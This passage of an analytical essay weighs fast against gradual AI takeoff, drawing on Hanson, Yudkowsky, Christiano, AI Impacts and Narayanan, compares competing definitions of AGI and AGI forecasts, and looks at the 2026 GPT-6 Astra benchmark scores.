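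Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help it make better tools. It keeps the best ones to itself and plans to keep improving them until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more good ideas would have saved the team. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

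Yudkowsky thought AI was different because of "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. A computer mouse helps an engineer a little with the next design, whereas a better AI would do the designing. He also thought intelligence was mostly "architecture", meaning general methods of learning, and that good architecture came from a few deep insights. A small team with the right insights could therefore build an AI that would at some point become able to improve itself strongly and soon approach the limits of its hardware. He thought this might take a week, but said two years would support his argument just as well.

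Hanson thought a mind was mostly accumulated content and that its architecture changed occasionally. Using makers of lawn mowers and mobile phones as examples, he also argued that the leading competitor gets further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. The lead is also smaller when firms buy parts from one another, or when rivals can find out what the leader is doing and copy it. Hanson believed that information had come to leak more easily over history, so the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly than those from earlier breakthroughs.

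He calculated that Yudkowsky's AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or roughly sixty doublings, in about a week. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected the AI to take some years to reach the critical point, and then to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it could develop nanotechnology.

Hanson also expected fast change, as his forecast for an economy of emulated brains shows. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly over whether one project would leave all the others behind.

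### What language models add to the debate

The success of language models supports Yudkowsky's view of learning. Hanson had defended Cyc, a long-running project whose staff write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence means being able to learn many things, rather than already knowing them. The systems that succeeded were general learners, and one basic network design now handles translation, programming and mathematics.

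But these models also need the content that Hanson emphasised. They train on trillions of words that many people wrote, and Patel and Han found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better designs did. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need far less experience than a person does. Current models need far more than a person, though he could fairly answer that they are not well designed.

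Hanson has also been right so far about the number of competitors. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and rival companies built their own models on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had the leading model at some point, and none has kept a large lead over the others. This does not test Yudkowsky's central claim, since no system can yet improve itself without people.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that the companies may also be leaking less than they used to. By Hanson's own reasoning, greater secrecy makes a large lead more likely. In 2008 he pointed out to Yudkowsky that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

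### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed with Yudkowsky that progress would be very fast once AI reached human level, but they disagreed about what would happen before then. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano's view that "merely very powerful" AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. The earlier systems might make the world economy grow by 50 percent a year, and the later ones by 100 percent. He thought the gap between them would probably be years rather than months or decades.

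His reason is that most technologies combine many smaller inventions and work fairly well without some of them. A team that can build something good in a year can usually build something slightly worse a little sooner, and if that version is worth a lot of money, somebody will sell it.

In 2018, Christiano proposed counting the transition as gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year.

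A transition can pass this test and still be extremely fast. In the table below, world output starts at 1. Its growth rate doubles every year in one case, while in the other it stays at 3 percent for five years and then jumps.

| Year | Growth when the rate doubles yearly | Output | Growth with a sudden jump | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.03 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.09 | 3% | 1.06 |
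| 3 | 12% | 1.22 | 3% | 1.09 |
| 4 | 24% | 1.52 | 3% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 48% | 2.24 | 3% | 1.16 |
| 6 | 96% | 4.40 | 233% | 3.86 |
| 7 | 192% | 12.8 | 233% | 12.8 |

When the growth rate doubles every year, output more than doubles from the start of year 2 to the end of year 5, before it first doubles within twelve months. That case is gradual by Christiano's test, while the sudden jump is not. Yet both economies end up almost 13 times as large after seven years. People get warning in the gradual case, because growth in year 3 is already four times the normal rate and the economy is drastically different by year 5. In the other case, there is no sign of the jump in the growth figures until it happens.

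Christiano's test measures world output, which depends on how widely AI is adopted as well as how capable it is. If a laboratory built a vastly better AI overnight and kept it to itself, world output would barely move. The test is therefore a good guide to how suddenly most people would feel the change, but it could miss a sudden advance inside an AI company.

A self-improvement loop does not by itself imply a jump in ability. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that a jump would require AI to go suddenly from being unable to improve AI to being able to do so. Progress so far looks more like Christiano's picture. METR's interviews suggest that AI has sped up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people, well before it could do the work alone. A threshold could still lie ahead. When AI takes over the last few tasks that only people can do, the limit on the speed of research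 rises steeply, so steady progress in automation could produce a sharp change in pace.

### Jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it was worth. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in only five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. The investigation called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

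*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that caused large and robust jumps, along with each event's likely causes. The sizes below are approximate.

| Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
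| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
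| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one jump of this kind. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps. Even in these trends, large and robust jumps averaged only about one per thousand years of data and accounted for 14 percent of total progress. So steady improvement should be the default expectation for a given technology in a given decade.

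We can learn more about AI from the causes of these jumps than from the averages. Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy, cost an enormous amount to develop, and did not work without a critical mass of material. Steady progress can also cause a jump, as it did with the transatlantic flight. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but they could not set a record for crossing the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were four times as fast as the best ships.

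AI could cause a sudden change wherever a job requires many abilities at once. A self-driving car must be safe in every respect before anyone lets it drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing cyclists. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews a general version of this argument and replies that one process often replaces another without causing a large jump, and that a new technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them. This reply seems right for office work, where a person can correct an AI's mistakes, but less convincing for work that nobody has time to supervise.

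Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on how researchers extend the earlier trend. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if earlier growth in ship size is treated as exponential. But warships of the period had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. No larger ship appeared for about forty years, so the faster curve predicted later ship sizes no better than population curves predicted later populations.

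A new technology may also change the rate of progress more than it changes the level. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. METR's figures for Anthropic may show a similar change in rate.

AI Impacts found no large jumps in AI progress. AlexNet, the program that made neural networks famous in 2012 by recognising images unusually well, was less than ten years ahead of the trend, although the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. Between 1984 and 2018, chess program ratings showed no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the usual rate. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, told Filan in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* that chess programs took roughly 50 years to go from amateur to superhuman play. The cases she had looked at suggested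 that AI commonly takes decades to cross the range of human ability, though she had often heard that it would do so quickly.

AI has since progressed much faster in mathematics than it did in chess. It reached the gold-medal standard in the leading high school competition in 2025 and settled a famous unsolved problem in 2026. Several generations of models came in between, each better than the last, so this was not necessarily a discontinuity. But the slow progress in chess is no longer a safe guide to how much warning people will get.

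### The argument from the human brain

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for expecting a jump near the human level comes from evolution. Human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and a very similar design, but only humans have built a technological civilisation. If a modest change in a brain can make such a large difference, a modest improvement to an AI might have a similarly large effect. An AI could also suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware.

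AI Impacts gives three main replies. First, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the abilities that make people so successful today, such as science and engineering. It is unclear that early humans were dramatically better at surviving and reproducing than their relatives were. AI developers are aiming directly at useful intellectual work, so they should be able to build systems that resemble people but are somewhat worse at this work before they build systems that match people.

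Second, much of human success may come from groups. Language lets people pass on discoveries, so each generation starts with more knowledge than the last. A person who grew up alone might not look so superior to a chimpanzee.

Third, if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers have good reason to use a lot of it early. They would already be running enormous systems as they approached the human level, so they could not surprise anyone with a cheap thousandfold increase. This has largely come true. Companies have been enlarging their training runs for years because larger runs kept producing better results.

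The replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. AI Impacts considers the question open and says it would take the argument more seriously if individual people turned out to be radically better than apes at something evolution had been selecting for. Language models also complicate the second reply. They absorb much of what human groups have written down, so a system that learns from experience no better than a person does can still start with more knowledge than any person has.

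### Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of adoption

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made the most influential case for slow adoption in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but over decades. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan's talk to machine-learning researchers, divides the path from invention to economic effect into four stages and applies them to software.

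1. **Methods.** The models themselves improve rapidly.
2. **Products.** Somebody has to turn a model's abilities into a thing that people can use, such as a coding agent.
3. **Early use.** People learn by trial and error what the product is good for. Programmers at first let agents write whatever they liked, then found that serious software needs more careful methods.
4. **Reorganisation.** Firms, professions and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan expects this to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even in software.

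Nobody knows what the last stage will look like. Narayanan guesses that if agents learn to write very large programs without serious faults, firms may stop buying standard software and make their own. They would then have to change whom they hire, how they are organised and who is responsible when a program fails, and they would have to make those decisions themselves even with a better model.

Unreliability also slows adoption. A score of 70 percent could mean that an agent always succeeds at 70 percent of tasks, and a firm can give it those tasks. It could also mean that the agent fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time on every task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Most tests do not distinguish these cases. Narayanan's group measured consistency, behaviour under small changes, awareness of mistakes and the severity of failures separately from accuracy. Over about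 two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

### Electric factories

Narayanan's main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through shafts, gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing only the steam engine with an electric source of power, and gained little. They gained much more when they realised that electricity could carry power wherever they needed it. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, as on an assembly line, but this required new layouts, training and ways of hiring. Narayanan says the change took 40 years.

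The history of electric power supports his view. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. According to the economist Paul David, who made this example famous in 1990, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power for American factory machinery in 1899. Two decades later, they supplied about half.

The same figures fit Smith's view that technologies spread abruptly once they are useful enough, since adoption was very slow for about seventeen years and then rose roughly tenfold in the next twenty. The comparison may also overstate the delay for AI. A factory owner often had to construct a new building, while a firm can start using a new model over the internet on the day of its release. AI might also help with some of the reorganising, but retraining staff and rewriting laws do not get faster just because the product is software.

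### Adoption in 2026

The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. If the share kept rising by six percentage points a year, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years, much faster than factories adopted electricity. However, a firm can report using AI without having changed how it works, so the survey mostly measures Narayanan's third stage and provides little information about the fourth.

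In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to a September article from MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Narayanan's account of programming explains the gap fairly well. He estimates that writing and fixing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work before AI. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and taking responsibility for it. Suppose that AI lets engineers code 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180 percent, while everything else takes as long as before. A release that used to take 100 days now takes 12 days of coding and 67 days of other work, or 79 days. The number of releases then rises by 27 percent, close to what the study found. The match is partly luck, because 180 percent is the top of the study's range and a third is a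 rough estimate. But it suggests that the shortfall needs no explanation beyond the fact that two-thirds of the job did not get faster.

Cheaper work can also increase the demand for workers. About ten years ago, Hinton predicted that almost no radiologists would be left within five years. Instead, radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically, and their numbers have grown. Narayanan attributes the growth partly to people wanting more of a service when it gets faster and cheaper.

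### Ability that runs ahead of use

Narayanan says his argument holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. An AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. It owns the models, its staff are enthusiastic, and mistakes in an experiment do little harm. Its systems could therefore become far better than anything the rest of the world has learned to use.

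In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate whether AI's effects will arrive suddenly. Cotra worries that companies will apply AI almost entirely to building better AI, so that most of its effects on the outside world come late and close together. The transition might take only a few years and feel sudden to people outside the companies. Narayanan predicts that the effects will remain gradual whatever happens inside the companies. He argues that an agent that books travel or runs part of a business has to learn from failures in real organisations, and that people are reluctant to be its test subjects while it still makes mistakes.

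Cotra and Narayanan agreed on one way to find out who is right. Narayanan said that if AI systems trained on games, code and simulations did well at messy real tasks, it would count strongly against his speed limit. Since then, reasoning models that started with mathematics and simple programming have become useful in many fields, which favours Cotra, but reliability has improved slowly, which favours Narayanan.

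Cotra also asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if outsiders could look inside the companies and saw AI systems leading teams, approving purchases and moving large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views. The published evidence does not yet meet that condition. METR has since had a partial look inside Anthropic, where Claude leads some research tasks under human supervision, but that is far from controlling a budget.

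Narayanan and Cotra were partly answering different questions. Narayanan was thinking of the point at which AI has changed almost every job, and the timing of that depends on the most cautious hospitals and courts. Cotra was thinking of the first drastic consequence anywhere, which might be a harmful use that no regulator or customer has a chance to delay. Some large effects already need little adoption. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software during 2026. One organisation with one model can find such flaws, and everyone who runs the software is affected. New medicines are at the other extreme, because clinical trials can involve thousands of patients and last 10 to 15 years, however good the system that designed the drug.

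Secrecy also weakens one of AI Impacts' reasons for expecting a smooth transition. Companies can copy finished software almost for free, so the first human-level AI might appear everywhere at once. AI Impacts argues that the change would still be small, because new software normally replaces something only slightly worse, as a new music player replaces an old one. This holds if companies release each model soon after building it. If they used several generations only in their own laboratories, customers would go straight from an old model to a much better one, even though ability had grown smoothly inside the company.

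### Which sceptical claims survive

Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks many of them argue about the wrong thing. He divides the view they oppose into three predictions: that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and that those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. Each prediction covers the direction, speed and scale of a change.

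Williams thinks it is no longer tenable to dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete, to predict confidently that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or to assume that human abilities rest on something no machine could reproduce. The record of past forecasts also counts against the doubters. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario in 2021 for the years up to 2026, and it has held up surprisingly well. In the week Williams was writing, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams reports that others have verified the proof.

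These successes concern what AI can do, mostly in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Forecasts of how long AI can work unaided have done less well, if Naam's comparison of *AI 2027* with OpenAI's data is right. The successes are also weak evidence about adoption, because AI can produce a proof without being widely used.

The remaining doubts are that recursive self-improvement may be slower than its proponents expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation of society more gradual. Williams supports these doubts partly because a prediction of the largest and fastest change in history needs very strong evidence. But he knows of no sceptical argument that settles the matter, so he thinks that sceptics must accept their opponents might be right, and that collective decisions should give this possibility a lot of weight.

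He adds that the people making the strongest of these arguments do not dispute the direction of change. Narayanan, for example, accepts that a transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution will come and disputes only how soon. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, Williams told Mounk that he expects a change at least that large "in a much shorter timeframe".

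## Whether a gradual spread of AI would count as AGI

Suppose AI takes over one task after another for twenty years, each time through a new product, and no single system ever stands out. Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. By an economic definition it probably has, although people could reasonably disagree by ten years about when. By definitions based on what one system can do, or how efficiently it learns, AGI might never arrive, even if people had very little work left.

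### Four definitions

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter uses the plural "systems", so it does not clearly require one machine to do all of that work.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a scale that rates AI systems by performance and breadth. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. The levels above that correspond to the top 10 percent, the top 1 percent and better than everyone. A system is general if it reaches its level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so a chess program can be superhuman but still narrow. On this scale, ChatGPT was already "Emerging"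 AGI in 2023.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare a system with a well-educated adult. They use a theory of human intelligence from psychology to divide ability into ten equally weighted parts, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed. A system with full marks in all ten would count as AGI. GPT-5 scored a little under 60 percent overall and almost nothing for storing new long-term memories.

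Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns tasks that its developers did not prepare it for. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

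### An economy of 100 occupations

A hypothetical economy shows how much these definitions can differ. It has 100 occupations, 60 mainly desk jobs and 40 mainly physical. Each consists of 100 tasks, and all 10,000 tasks are worth the same at the start. For each task that AI takes over, engineers build a separate system that works unsupervised and does the task better than a typical professional. No system can do or learn a second task. AI takes over desk work first, but at the end people still do one task in every desk job and 11 in every physical job.

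| Year | Desk tasks automated | Physical tasks automated | All tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 10 | 75% | 20% | 53% |
| 15 | 90% | 55% | 76% |
| 20 | 99% | 89% | 95% |

If "most" in OpenAI's charter means more than half, the collection of systems passes the test shortly after year 9. On a stricter reading of 90 percent, it doesn't pass until nearly year 19.

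"Economically valuable" also has two readings, because work can be valued at current prices or at the prices of year 0, and the choice matters just as much. Suppose that automation cuts the price of a task by 90 percent and that people go on buying the same amount of everything. In year 10, AI does 53 percent of the tasks but accounts for only about 10 percent of spending, because the work that people still do has kept its price, an effect that Baumol described. At current prices, AI does most of the work by value only in about year 19, when it has taken over 91 percent of the tasks, whereas at the prices of year 0 it does so almost ten years earlier.

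On Google DeepMind's scale, each of these systems remains narrow. Together, they outperform the typical professional at most desk tasks from just after year 5. But the collection isn't general either, because it can't learn new skills and engineers have to build each addition.

The profile of human abilities gives a similar answer for a different reason. A system that checks invoices might earn a few marks for reading and arithmetic and none for most other abilities. All the systems together could probably cover knowledge, mathematics, vision and hearing, but each one is fixed once engineers have built it, so the collection would get no marks for storing new memories. The profile also doesn't depend on employment, so a single model could earn full marks in year 0 even if no firm used it.

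A collection of AI systems that automates even 10,000 tasks would fail Chollet's test if each new system took engineers six months and a million examples, while a person could learn the same task from a colleague in two weeks. After 20 years, the collection would be no closer to passing than at the start.

| Definition | Any single system | The whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, at year-0 prices | Never | Shortly after year 9 |
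| OpenAI's charter, at current prices | Never | About year 19 |
| "Competent" AGI on Google DeepMind's scale | Never | Broad enough just after year 5, but unable to learn |
| Full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' profile | Never | Never, for lack of memory |
| Learning as efficiently as a person | Never | Never, while people have to build each system |

The answer depends partly on whether a collection can count as one system and partly on who or what adds new members to it. If AI also did the engineers' job, the last three answers in the right-hand column could change.

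### Drexler's case for services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) builds its account of advanced AI around that possibility. Drexler objects that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a single mind with its own goals. He looks instead at how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and at what the systems do, which is provide services. He expects these services to expand until they cover practically everything at a superintelligent level, and he calls the result "comprehensive AI services".

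Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a future translation program that could handle hundreds of languages and complicated puns better than any human translator, yet would have no wish to do anything else, or even to get better at translating. Other services could design rockets or run presidential campaigns, but the campaign service couldn't design a rocket. Physical technology developed the same way. The human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines because that worked better than combining them.

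Such a collection sounds like Bundy's "Big Switch" between specialised systems, which fails when a task has no specialist. Drexler answers that the services "can include the service of developing new services, both narrow and broad". Suppose a city wants a system for inspecting bridges and none exists. One service collects photographs and engineers' reports, another proposes a design, another trains the system, and another tests it on bridges with known faults. City officials say what they want and approve the result. The collection can now inspect bridges, although none of its services has changed itself.

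Drexler treats general intelligence as equivalent to a general ability to develop new capabilities. He distinguishes learning from competence, which are bound together in a person but can be separate in a machine. A surgeon has to learn surgery before operating, but in a collection of AI services, one service can do the learning and another can operate. The collection looks narrow at any moment if judged by its parts, but there is no fixed limit on the capabilities it can add over time.

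In the 100-occupation economy, a development service would take over from the engineers. If it needed six months and a million examples for each new system, little would change. If it could build one in two weeks from a few demonstrations, the collection of systems would learn about as efficiently as a person does, and would meet both Chollet's definition and Google DeepMind's condition about new skills. This could happen in year 6 or in year 25, depending on how good the development service is, and the date would be hard to predict from the share of tasks already automated.

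Automating AI research also matters for an intelligence explosion. Slate Star Codex reports that Drexler's services would not improve themselves, and that automating all of AI research would be an odd project that nobody would choose first. This is hard to reconcile with Drexler's summary, which lists AI research among the tasks open to automation and expects advances to accelerate as a result, with people's share of the work shrinking towards zero. Drexler rejects the idea of one agent rewriting itself and instead describes improvement across many systems, as in the successor case that AI companies follow now.

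### The missing learner

The most serious objection to counting a collection of AI services as AGI is that no single learner in it carries knowledge from one task to the next. When a nurse becomes a hospital manager, she already knows which forms the wards ignore and why the night shift is short of staff. An AI nursing service and an AI management service may each outperform her at every listed task, but neither has the knowledge she brings from nursing to management.

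Drexler has part of an answer, because machines can pool experience in ways that people cannot. After one self-driving car records an unusual junction, its developer can use the recording to train every car in the fleet. Developers could likewise train the management service on the nursing service's records. But somebody has to realise that the records are relevant, and recognising such relevance is much of what transfer involves. To do this, the development service would need to understand both jobs well.

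Slate Star Codex raises the related problem that some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have almost no past examples to train on. People handle them with common sense, which they get from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. According to the review, Drexler agrees that such tasks may need a system that has a fairly complete model of the world, can reason across subjects, and can learn as it goes. But he maintains that this system would still be a service and need not be an agent with its own aims.

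That may be a good reply about safety, which is Drexler's main concern, but it is weaker about generality. A service that can reason across all subjects and learn on the job would by itself come close to being AGI on three of the four definitions, so the collection would be general largely because it included that service.

Events since 2019 support the same conclusion. When the review was written, it was still plausible to claim that there was no reason to write one AI that both translates languages and plays Go. Today a single language model translates, proves theorems and writes code, and companies build thousands of separate products on a few such models. Drexler was right that people would meet AI mostly as a range of services, but those services share a common learner, although it does most of its learning before anyone uses it. A twenty-year spread through separate systems is therefore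 unlikely to happen, though imagining one is a useful way to test the definitions.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of these general models, in September 2026. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), company president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch, then ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". A few days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Gary Marcus, who had the same complaint about Altman's Singularity claim, objected that such announcements muddy the debate, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

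Much of the argument was about the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which is based on Chollet's approach. It puts an AI into simple games without instructions, so the AI has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also let it keep its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories so it could keep using them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none. That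 is 34 points higher than its score under the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had already made its case for such features in July, when *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported similar changes to the harness for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain for Astra is therefore real, but comparisons between models have to use the same harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage, like many other reports, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent Sol had scored under the Standard harness.

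The two scores raise the question about collections again on a small scale. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) describes the lower score as closer to a measure of the model alone, and the higher one as a measure of a complete, specially tuned system that includes the model. A person playing the games also remembers the previous move, so it seems fair to let a machine do so. ARC Prize reports both scores, but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness too.

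ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many moves they needed. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of moves even after AI could finish the games. People do still have an advantage in cost, since the run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, which would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts at a game.

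ARC Prize still writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This fits its definition of AGI, which covers any skill a person can acquire. Astra has shown efficient learning on one family of small puzzles, which is still far from learning a trade.

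Astra falls short of the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is to outperform humans at most valuable work with high autonomy. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports scores of 72.6 percent on operating a computer, 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on automating multi-step workflows. These figures do not compare Astra with people directly, but a system that fails more than half of such workflows is hard to describe as meeting that standard. OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra meets it.

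### How the definition moves the forecast

Forecasts of AGI vary for the same reasons. Metaculus, a website where people submit and update predictions, has two long-running questions about it. On 26 July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered one question and about 1,900 the other. Since the crowds are similar and the date is the same, most of the four-year gap must come from the questions' different definitions of general AI.

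The weaker question requires an AI to pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well at school mathematics and learn an old video game from limited play. The stronger one adds a long conversation test with images and sound, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. Many people who expect excellent software soon are much less confident about robots' manual dexterity.

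The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on its panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predictions, expects it in 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the expert forecast implies only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80 percent.

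Newspapers could therefore accurately report that forecasters expect AGI in two years, six years or about 25 years. Metaculus and the institute differ partly because Metaculus attracts volunteers interested in the subject, while the panel consists of invited experts. But much of the gap must come from the word "every" in the institute's definition. In the 100-occupation economy, AI does 99 percent of desk tasks in year 20 and still doesn't meet that definition, because people remain better at something in each of the 60 desk jobs.

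Neither Metaculus question would resolve positively in that economy either, because both require a single unified system and exclude a set of specialised programs joined together. Forecasters who expected AI to spread gradually through separate systems would have to answer "never", however large an economic effect they expected.

### A change without a first moment

According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Brockman suggested that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI arrived around the time of Astra. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, as reported by 吴, expects AGI to blend smoothly into growth that is already under way, and thinks nobody will be able to find the turning point even in hindsight.

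AGI could still have arrived even if no single moment marked its arrival. No particular second turns a child into an adult, yet a three-year-old is a child and a forty-year-old is an adult. It would be a mistake to conclude that nobody ever grows up because one more second cannot make the difference, and philosophers have discussed where that argument goes wrong since antiquity. Arguing that today's systems may as well count as AGI already because there is no sharp line makes the same mistake in the opposite direction.

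One standard treatment of vagueness, developed by the philosopher Kit Fine in the 1970s, works well here. It considers every reasonable way of making a vague word precise. A statement is true if it holds on all of them, false if it holds on none, and neither if it holds on only some. If we use OpenAI's definition at year 0 prices and let "most" mean anything from 50 to 90 percent, "AGI has arrived" is false until shortly after year 9 and true from just before year 19. For the almost ten years in between, it is neither, and two people can disagree about it without disagreeing about any fact.

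But vagueness explains only some of the disagreement. Those two people will agree if they wait, because by year 20 the share of automated work is above every reasonable threshold. Waiting won't settle a disagreement between someone who follows OpenAI's charter and someone who follows Chollet, because they mean different things by "AGI". The collection that satisfies the charter's definition in year 20 may be no closer to satisfying Chollet's than it was at the start, so they have to say which property they are talking about.

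### Where the date matters

For some years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so a great deal of money depended on when that happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the companies tried to make the clause workable.

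When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI spoke only of licensing its "pre-AGI" technologies, and the definition of AGI in its charter was too vague to use in a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had defined AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

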